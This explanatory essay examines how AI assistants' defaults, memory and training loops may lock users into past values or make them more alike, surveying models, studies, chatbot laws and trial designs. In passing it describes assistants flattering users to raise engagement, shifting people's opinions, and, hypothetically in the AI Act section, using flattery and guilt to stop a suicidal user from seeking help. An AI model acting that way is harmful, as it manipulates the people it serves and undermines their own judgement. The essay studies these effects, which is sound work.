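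The pull in the basic model holds each user to her own past, and no company chooses where she ends up. Users don't become more alike as a result. If two users' circumstances change at the same speed, both users lag behind those changes by the same distance, so the difference between them stays constant.

A shared preset works differently. As a simple illustration with invented rates, suppose people are pulled towards their own view at a rate of 0.1 and towards one preset, C, at 0.02. Each person settles where the two pulls balance:

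V = (0.1 × own view + 0.02 × C) ÷ 0.12

The differences between people shrink to 0.1 ÷ 0.12, or about 83% of their former size. The average also moves a sixth of the way to the preset. If people's own views average 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the preset is 70, the new average is 45.

An extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues gives the same result. In it, the assistant represents each user's values as a blend of her own and values set by the developer. If the assistant pulls users towards this blend with a strength of 0.2, and a tenth of the blend comes from the developer, the pull towards the developer's values is 0.02. Ordinary social influence can have a larger effect. If two opposed groups also pull on each other at 0.05, the differences between them shrink to 50% without the developer's values in the blend and 45% with them.

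| | Lock-in to one's own past | Homogenisation around a preset |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant pulls people towards | Their own earlier values | The same point for everyone |
| Differences between people | Stay the same if circumstances change alike for everyone | Shrink |
| Effect of faster personal updating | Smaller gap | Weaker pull towards the preset |
| What would show it | Long-term users change more slowly than new users after the same event | Users of one assistant grow more alike than non-users |

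Measured losses of variety in writing are evidence of homogenisation, but they don't show lock-in. Personalisation could reduce homogenisation but worsen lock-in. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that it might lock users into their current values by making them too comfortable. More varied assistants may also preserve differences. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that varied assistants and closer interaction between person and AI helped keep people's work diverse in experiments on writing stories and generating hypotheses.

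### The lock-in hypothesis

A population could also become locked in without any company choosing a default, if assistants and users learn from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead people to agree on false beliefs that are hard to change.

In their model, *n* people estimate some unknown quantity and tell an assistant what they believe. The assistant combines the answers and reports back. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimate. They count that estimate twice, and the assistant then learns from the result. Confidence grows faster than the evidence for it. Let *c* be the weight the assistant gives each person's belief, and *t* the weight each person gives the assistant's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group settles on a false belief if:

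*n* × *c* × *t* > 1

With 100 people, the condition holds if both weights are slightly above 0.1. How easily they reach that level depends on how the assistant combines beliefs. If it gives each person a weight of 1 ÷ *n*, as in an average, the condition becomes *t* > 1, so people would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people do tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

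They also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an AI "authority", which had learned its views from them. On all four topics tested, the agents converged near one extreme. But the simulation told the agents how much to trust the authority and used the same small model for every role, so real people might not converge like this.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's models over a year. Researchers measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When the heaviest users were tracked individually, the effect on the study's main measure was not statistically significant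 (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may have attracted different uses, for instance. The measure also covers only the topics people wrote about, and people who discuss the same few topics can still hold opposing beliefs. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes work that points the opposite way, in which groups of people and AI kept their variety longer than groups of people or AI alone because the people kept adding new ideas.

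The models also give different results for fast updating. It helps in the model by Tomašev and colleagues because each assistant learns from one person. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI system that learns from everybody. If it updates too fast, it mostly relearns beliefs it has already shaped, and no way of weighting people's views reliably improves what the population learns. Several systems that each learn from a particular community or topic do better. A company might therefore update an assistant's memory of each user quickly but retrain the shared model more slowly.

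### Testing the assumptions

No one has measured the strength of the pull, *a*, in real users, and the model doesn't specify whether a step is a day or a year. The closest measurement comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, in which up to ten minutes with an assistant shifted participants towards personal priorities by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with reading a fixed AI text. The shift had disappeared by the end of the next task, which the 200 participants did without AI. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, moral judgements stayed changed for two weeks, but that chatbot had instructions to persuade. Daily use might keep renewing a pull that fades within minutes, but no study has followed users' values for long enough to find out.

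In the short term, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in the same direction, not towards each person's past values. Yet people's rankings of values did not become more alike, and they varied slightly more immediately after the conversations. This is possible because a shared shift can change the average without reducing the differences between people.

Another assumption is that people trust an assistant to the extent that it matches their values. In the model, this determines how much they use it, but the pull stays the same even if they hardly use it at all. Making the pull proportional to use changes the worked case considerably:

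| How the pull behaves | Gap with updating at 0.1 | Gap with updating at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, as in the original | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Falls as people use a mismatched assistant less | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| The same, but flattery hides most of the mismatch | 0.30 | 0.88 |

These figures use the paper's usual value for how sensitive people are to a mismatch, except in the last row, where that sensitivity is 80% lower. People who drift away from an outdated assistant therefore avoid most of the lock-in, unless its flattery keeps them using it.

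Memory may not hold people to their past. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites research in which models agreed with a user more when given a memory profile of that user. If an assistant adopts whatever the lawyer says today, M equals V and the pull disappears. But constant agreement could make her slower to notice that her circumstances have changed. That would lower *w*, and halving *w* doubles the gap even when the assistant has no pull.

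People may also resist influence, which the equations don't allow for because every influence in them pulls people towards its source. Or people may switch to another product. A new assistant without the old one's memory has no outdated picture of the user, so switching should work well against lock-in to one's own past.

Switching assistants would do less to counter a lean that products share. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The families mostly shifted the posts in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. In a simulation on a real Twitter network, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times as much as it did from a single round of editing, because people responded to each other's edited posts.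 Someone who switched to another of these models, or stopped using AI, would still read posts that other people had edited with AI.

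## Choosing and testing an assistant's defaults

Nobody has measured how strongly an assistant influences its users' values, but a company that releases one still has to decide how it behaves without instructions. The company can use evidence from earlier products to choose these defaults, then test in trials whether the defaults change what people expect of each other.

### Six rules and their costs

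The usual starting point is to preset **what informed users would pick**. This isn't always what the majority wants, because the wrong preset may hurt some people more than others. Suppose 60% of users would like an assistant to remember past chats, 40% would not, and a third of each group never opens the settings. If memory is on, 13% of users are stuck with memory they don't want. If it is off, 20% go without memory they would have liked. But if unwanted memory is three times as bad for a person as missing memory, "off" is the better preset. (The numbers are invented.)

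Finding out what informed users want is hard, because people get used to what they have. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies of defaults and noted a few in which the effect lasted after the preset was removed. Lemken argues that polls will therefore understate support for replacing a preset people have lived with. A company can reduce this problem by letting people try both options before asking which they prefer, since Google users underrated Bing until they had used it. It should also ask what they would want for everyone, because many students who used TikTok would have preferred that nobody did.

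**Active choice** avoids guessing what people want. In one experiment in Lemken's review, bus passengers could pay a little extra to offset their carbon emissions. The share who paid was 17.7% when they could ignore the offer and 26.5% when they had to answer yes or no. Lemken thinks active choice is hard to oppose on grounds of autonomy, but it can leave people worse off when the subject is technical or unfamiliar. An assistant also makes too many small decisions to ask about each one.

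**Presets fitted to the person** can suit more people than a single preset. In a study of retirement investments, 60% of participants accepted a preset chosen for their age, while 42% accepted a generic one. But people may keep a fitted preset that leaves out something they want. In a similar study, the age-based preset was not a socially responsible fund, and 4.4% of people switched to one, compared with 6.5% of those given a generic preset and 12.1% of those who had to choose without a preset. Fitting presets also requires personal data and makes changes harder to notice, because users can't compare notes about a preset they don't share.

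**Making a setting equally easy to change in either direction** makes it easier to infer what people want from what they do. In a laboratory experiment, 59% of participants kept a preselected donation when they had to solve small puzzles to change it, and 34% kept it when changing it took no effort. In another study, parents had to telephone to change their child's school lunch. All of them kept the unhealthy menu when it was the default, and 98% kept the healthier one when that was the default, so both figures are weak evidence of what parents wanted. However, extra effort sometimes protects people, for example when a child needs a parent's permission to loosen a setting.

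**Disclosing a preset and the reason for it** seems to weaken its effect very little. Lemken found four studies that tested disclosure, most of which reported about the same effect with and without it. In one, people gave an average of €1.82 to a climate fund without a preset and €2.95 when €8 was preselected. They gave about €3 if they also read that the preset might influence them, or that its purpose was to encourage larger gifts. This also means disclosure may not protect people much, just as warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting opinions. The Behavioural Insights Team knew of no test of the disclaimers that AI companies attach to their products.

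**Deliberate variety** means giving different users different presets. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who share one career adviser, spreading them evenly over ten versions with independent leans would cut the typical error in the average advice from 5 points to about 1.6 (5 ÷ √10). But some users will get a version that suits them less, and the company can no longer say how its assistant behaves. Variety is also unsuitable for questions with one correct answer, such as the dose of a medicine.

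### Training and memory

Conversations with an assistant often contain other people's words. A user who wants help with a reply may paste in a friend's message, and if the user's chats are set to be used for training, the company may train on that message. This could weaken the norm of confidentiality between friends. If most people's chats go into training, users may come to see passing on a friend's message as normal, and friends may stop objecting.

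Apple's tracking prompt is the closest precedent for asking users whether an assistant may train on their chats. Few people had turned tracking off when it was on by default, but most refused once apps had to ask, which favours asking everyone about training. The "yes" and "no" buttons should be equally prominent, unlike the controls in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, and training should stay off until the user answers.

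Starting with training off also makes mistakes easier to correct. Someone who would have agreed can turn it on later, but someone who objects can't remove their conversations from a model the company has already trained. In Europe, the GDPR's rule on private defaults also favors this default. However, the company may lose most of its training conversations, and the assistant could end up learning mainly from people who worry less about privacy.

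An assistant's memory could weaken a related norm, that people let old remarks drop. A woman who complained about her sister in March may not want the quarrel to affect the advice she gets in October, and her sister never agreed to have it stored.

People differed widely over read receipts, and they may differ as much over memory. That favours active choice, but new users can't yet know how useful memory will be to them. The assistant could therefore wait to ask until memory would first help, for instance by offering to remember the student's laptop budget. It could leave out health information and facts about other people unless the user asks it to store them. Asking again after a year would also limit the harm from outdated information about the user. Some people will find the questions tiresome, and those who decline memory will have to repeat themselves.

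### Advice in personal conflicts

The way an assistant responds by default to questions about quarrels could weaken the norms that people apologise when they are wrong and that friends can tell each other when they are wrong. Active choice, where users must pick a setting themselves, is of little use here. Hardly anyone would choose a setting labelled as flattery, and people who want support may not realise how much of it they are getting.

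Ratings collected just after a reply are a poor guide too, since people may prefer an assistant that agrees with them without finding its advice more useful. A company could instead ask users a few weeks later, when the quarrel is over, which reply helped.

A short survey could also ask people how they would like the other person's assistant to behave. If the woman wants her own assistant to support her but her sister's to be candid, the sisters are in the same kind of trap as the students on TikTok, because each would give up some comfort if the other did too. This is a guess, but the survey could test it.

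The evidence favours an assistant that describes how the other person may see things and tactfully names any fault that is clear from the user's own account. The experiment with a neutral assistant suggested that staying neutral may not be enough. Users who only want sympathy could ask for it.

People are more inclined to return to a supportive assistant, so a company may lose users if it makes candour the default and its rivals don't. The assistant also gets only one side of a conflict. If it encourages users to apologise too readily, it may send someone back to a partner who mistreats them. It should acknowledge what it can't tell from one person's account and avoid treating every conflict as a misunderstanding.

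### Asking before acting

Assistants can now send messages, book tables and buy things. This puts at risk the norm that people read what goes out under their name and answer for it. If assistants routinely send messages their users haven't read, colleagues may stop holding each other to that norm, and "my assistant sent it" could become an acceptable excuse.

If an assistant asked about everything, users would stop paying attention. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. People evidently heed some warnings much more than others, so an assistant should save its questions for actions that matter.

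A simple test is whether the harm that a question prevents is greater than the interruption it causes:

ask if (chance the user would object) × (cost of the mistake) × (chance the user reads the question) > cost of asking

Suppose users would object to 1% of the emails an assistant is about to send, each mistake takes 30 minutes to put right, and users read half of the questions properly. Asking saves an average of nine seconds per email. If it takes five seconds to answer, the assistant should ask. If the assistant is only saving a draft, and a mistake takes a minute to fix, asking saves 0.3 seconds and isn't worth it. (The numbers are invented.)

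By this calculation, an assistant should ask before an action that spends money, reaches another person or is hard to undo. Users could relax the rule for one kind of action at a time, as Gemini's permission settings partly allow. But the calculation counts only the user's own time. A careless message also burdens the person who receives it, which is a reason to ask somewhat more often than users would choose for themselves.

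### Recipes, travel and neutrality

When someone asks for a quick dinner idea without mentioning meat, or for a two-week holiday without saying whether she is willing to fly, the assistant's first suggestion works like a default. In a restaurant study that Lemken reviewed, the share of customers choosing a dish rose from 34% to 60% when the restaurant called it the dish of the day. At a buffet, people took 0.3 packets of butter each when they had to ask staff for it, compared with 0.7 when it was on display. An assistant's first suggestions could change what people consider an ordinary dinner or holiday.

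One camp argues that these presets should lean towards **moral caution**. Producing meat harms animals and flying harms the climate, and neither animals nor future people have a say in what the user orders. Even a fair chance that animal suffering matters greatly is reason to give it some weight. A plant-based preset is therefore the cautious choice if it barely inconveniences the user, who can ask for beef instead of a bean chilli. In this view, the assistant should explain why its presets are cautious and let users turn that caution off. Lemken likewise considers a default easier to justify when existing commercial defaults harm third parties.

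Critics can accept that these harms are real and still object that people disagree about what caution requires. One devout user might think a cautious assistant would never suggest alcohol, and another might think the same of contraception or hotels for unmarried couples. Someone has to decide which moral risks count, and a company that decides for a billion people could spread its mistakes widely.

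Deferring to experts doesn't settle which default to choose. In a survey that Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60% of American ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, but only 19% of professors outside philosophy did. The ethicists were about as likely as the professors outside philosophy to report having eaten such meat at their last evening meal. A default that strongly favors one view could also backfire, much as higher suggested tips led more taxi passengers to leave no card tip.

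A second camp would follow **majority practice**, which gives most people what they expect. But an assistant that always suggests the most common option makes that option seem more common than it is. If 70% of a country's dinners contain meat, suggesting meatless dishes 30% of the time would be more accurate than always suggesting meat. Majority practice also depends partly on earlier defaults, such as what supermarkets display and what restaurants list first on their menus, so following it may preserve choices that nobody made deliberately.

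A third camp wants assistants to be **neutral**. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, tells the assistant not to pursue an agenda of its own. Any dish the assistant suggests favours something, so critics usually object that neutrality doesn't exist, but some presets still steer people less than others. A company could measure the difference by comparing what users cook after an ordinary suggestion with what they cook after choosing from a balanced list. It could also ask vegetarians and meat-eaters whether they find the assistant fair. A preset that both groups consider fair is neutral in a useful sense, even if it isn't neutral towards animals.

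**Public input** could help settle which values a preset should reflect. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an assistant, then trained a model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge replies and changed some parts of its Model Spec that conflicted with their judgments. These exercises give a company better grounds than its staff's opinions, but they can't represent animals or people who aren't born yet. Respondents also judge from what they are used to, so the problem with relying on majority practice remains.

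For recipes and travel, a reasonable compromise is for the assistant to suggest two or three options that differ on the disputed point, such as a chickpea curry and a chicken one, or a train journey and a flight. It could then remember which kind the user prefers. Advocates of caution would get less than they want, but users would regularly see an alternative without the assistant ranking it first.

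### Who decides, and what the law requires

Unless a law requires otherwise, the company that trains the assistant decides its defaults and how far operators and users may change them. Legislatures have begun to make some of these decisions, mostly for children.

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI for users of all ages. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* dates the ban from 2 February 2025 and notes that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, lists conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behaviour or aim to do so. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision,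 lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Few ordinary defaults would meet all of these conditions. An assistant that quietly favours plant-based recipes might change what people cook, but this is unlikely to cause significant harm. An assistant that uses flattery and guilt to stop a suicidal user from seeking help comes much closer to meeting them. The ban doesn't cover a gradual change in what people expect of each other when no individual decision causes significant harm.

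On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations and notes that the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises a digital rights group, writes that the proposal covers manipulative design, addictive features and AI agents that act on people's behalf. Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes much of it but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users.

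American states have passed more specific laws about companion chatbots, which they generally define as systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the laws of Oregon and Washington, and the first of California's two. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support. *A Victory for Children* (California State Senate) summarises the final version in the words of the legislators who wrote it. New York's first law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of each conversation and every three hours, according to the National Law Review. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives the text of its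 second.

| Law | Status | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A notice that the chatbot is artificial if people might think it human; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| Oregon SB 1546 | From January 2027 | For minors, reasonable measures against rewards or affirmations that maximise use, and against feigned distress when a user wants to leave |
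| Washington HB 2225 | From January 2027 | For minors, an hourly notice, and measures against excessive praise meant to prolong use or create attachment |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | For children, time limits, no notifications and limited memory, which only a parent can change; reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery |
| New York S9051 | From January 2027 | For minors, no flattery or sycophancy, and no use of health or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before |

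California's and New York's new laws therefore set two of the presets discussed above, memory and agreement, for users under 18, but they differ in how precisely they describe agreement. *SB 1119* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses a June draft that defined an assistant as sycophantic if it validated users' wishes with the main purpose or main effect of increasing engagement, and as excessively sycophantic if this was likely to impair users' ability to decide for themselves.

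New York's law doesn't define flattery, so companies may not know whether an assistant is allowed to tell a 16-year-old that an essay is excellent, even when it is. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Gluck, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, companies may make their assistants cold towards teenagers.

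New York's law could also change presets for adults. It covers general assistants that hold ongoing conversations, and it lets companies offer the restricted features only to users they have verified as adults. A company that doesn't want to check everyone's age could apply the teenagers' presets to everyone whose age it hasn't verified. If that happened, researchers could study the effects by surveying users in New York and a neighbouring state before January 2027 and again afterwards.

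### A trial that could detect a new norm

None of these laws requires anyone to find out whether defaults change norms. Trials that assign defaults to scattered individuals can miss effects that depend on other people, as the feed experiments showed. A better trial would assign the same default to everyone in a workplace or school.

Take the preset on asking before acting. A company could randomly divide several hundred workplaces into two groups. In the first, the assistant shows users every message before sending it. In the second, it sends routine messages by itself. Employees in both groups can change the setting with equal effort. The researchers would ask everyone the same questions before the start and after three and six months:

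- Do you read messages before your assistant sends them?
- Do you think people should?
- Out of 100 colleagues here, how many do?
- Out of 100 colleagues here, how many would criticise someone who didn't?

The first question is about behaviour, the second is about personal values, and the third and fourth measure the descriptive and injunctive norms. The researchers could check answers to the first question against the assistant's records and pay people for accurate guesses on the third and fourth.

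After six months, the researchers would remove both presets and require everyone to actively choose from the same options. Switching the first group to the second group's preset would be less informative, because the new preset would also influence users' choices. The researchers would also need to clear the assistant's memory of each user's habits, or it might keep acting as it had under the old preset. Any differences between the groups three months later could not be due to a preset still in place.

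| What still differs between the groups after nine months | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The presets worked only while they were in place |
| Only what people do | Habit |
| Also how many colleagues they think do it | A descriptive norm changed |
| Also how many they think would criticise | An injunctive norm changed |
| Also what they think people should do | Personal values changed |

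Employees who join after the sixth month would be especially informative because they never had either preset, so they can't have formed a habit from it. If newcomers in the first group read their messages more often than newcomers in the second, they probably learned to do so from their colleagues.

### How many people it needs

Suppose that in the second group, 50% of employees believe most colleagues would criticise someone who sends messages unread, and the researchers want to be able to detect a figure of 53% in the first. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on a bell curve. If they assigned individuals, each group would need:

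*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350

A standard correction for counting whole people raises this to about 4,400.

People in the same workplace tend to give similar answers, so 50 colleagues tell researchers less than 50 strangers would. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. If *m* people answer in each workplace, the number needed grows by a factor of:

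1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 50 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Each group then needs about 15,300 people in 306 workplaces.

| People who answer per workplace | People per group | Workplaces per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,400 | 642 |
| 50 | 15,300 | 306 |
| 200 | 48,400 | 243 |

Adding workplaces helps far more than surveying more people in each. Even with unlimited employees per workplace, the trial would need at least about 220 workplaces per group. Adjusting for answers collected before the trial would reduce the required sample, while dropouts would increase it.

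A larger change is much easier to detect. A trial looking for a rise from 50% to 60% needs only about 1,400 people in 29 workplaces per group. In their giving experiments, Everett and colleagues found differences of 8 to 12 percentage points in the share of other people participants expected to donate, but they asked participants right after the decision. Effects that last for months could well be smaller. A university team could probably run the smaller trial in one large employer's offices. The larger trial would need a company that already supplies hundreds of workplaces, as the main AI companies do.

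### What researchers and companies have run so far

No AI company appears to have published a trial that assigns defaults to whole groups, measures what people expect of each other and then removes the defaults. Researchers have done each part separately, mostly in studies of other topics.

In a study published in 2009, Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen for a year to a radio drama about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought was normal and how they behaved, but did little to change their personal beliefs. So a trial can measure changes in norms separately from changes in personal beliefs.

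In a later study of 56 American schools with about 24,000 pupils, Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow encouraged small groups of pupils in half of the schools to publicly oppose bullying and other conflict. Over a year, those schools had 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than the others. If the correlation between pupils in the same school were 0.05, a trial of that size could detect a rise in the share of pupils who hold a belief from 50% to about 59%, but would probably miss a rise to 53%.

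Withdrawing a preset is also practical. In one study that Lemken reviewed, staff at a government office found their adjustable desks raised to standing height each morning. They stood for 13.1% of working hours, up from 1.8%, and some of the effect remained after the desks went back to their old setting. The remaining effect could be habit or a new norm.

The closest trial with AI took place in a Turkish high school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in total, to a chatbot that answered maths questions freely, one that mainly gave hints, or no chatbot. When the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used the first kind scored 17% lower in an exam than those who had never had one. The two chatbots differed in their default behaviour, and the classes were existing groups in which a norm could form. But the researchers studied learning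 and didn't report whether pupils came to see asking for the answer as acceptable.

Technology companies can run such trials too. Facebook's researchers described in 2021 how they assign whole clusters of connected users to different versions of a product, mainly to measure effects on use. Microsoft took part in an experiment that gave its Copilot assistant to some employees at more than 50 firms and recorded their emails and meetings for months, but the experiment assigned Copilot to individuals rather than to teams. Either company could have learned something about norms by adding a few survey questions about colleagues or friends and, in Microsoft's case, also assigning whole teams.
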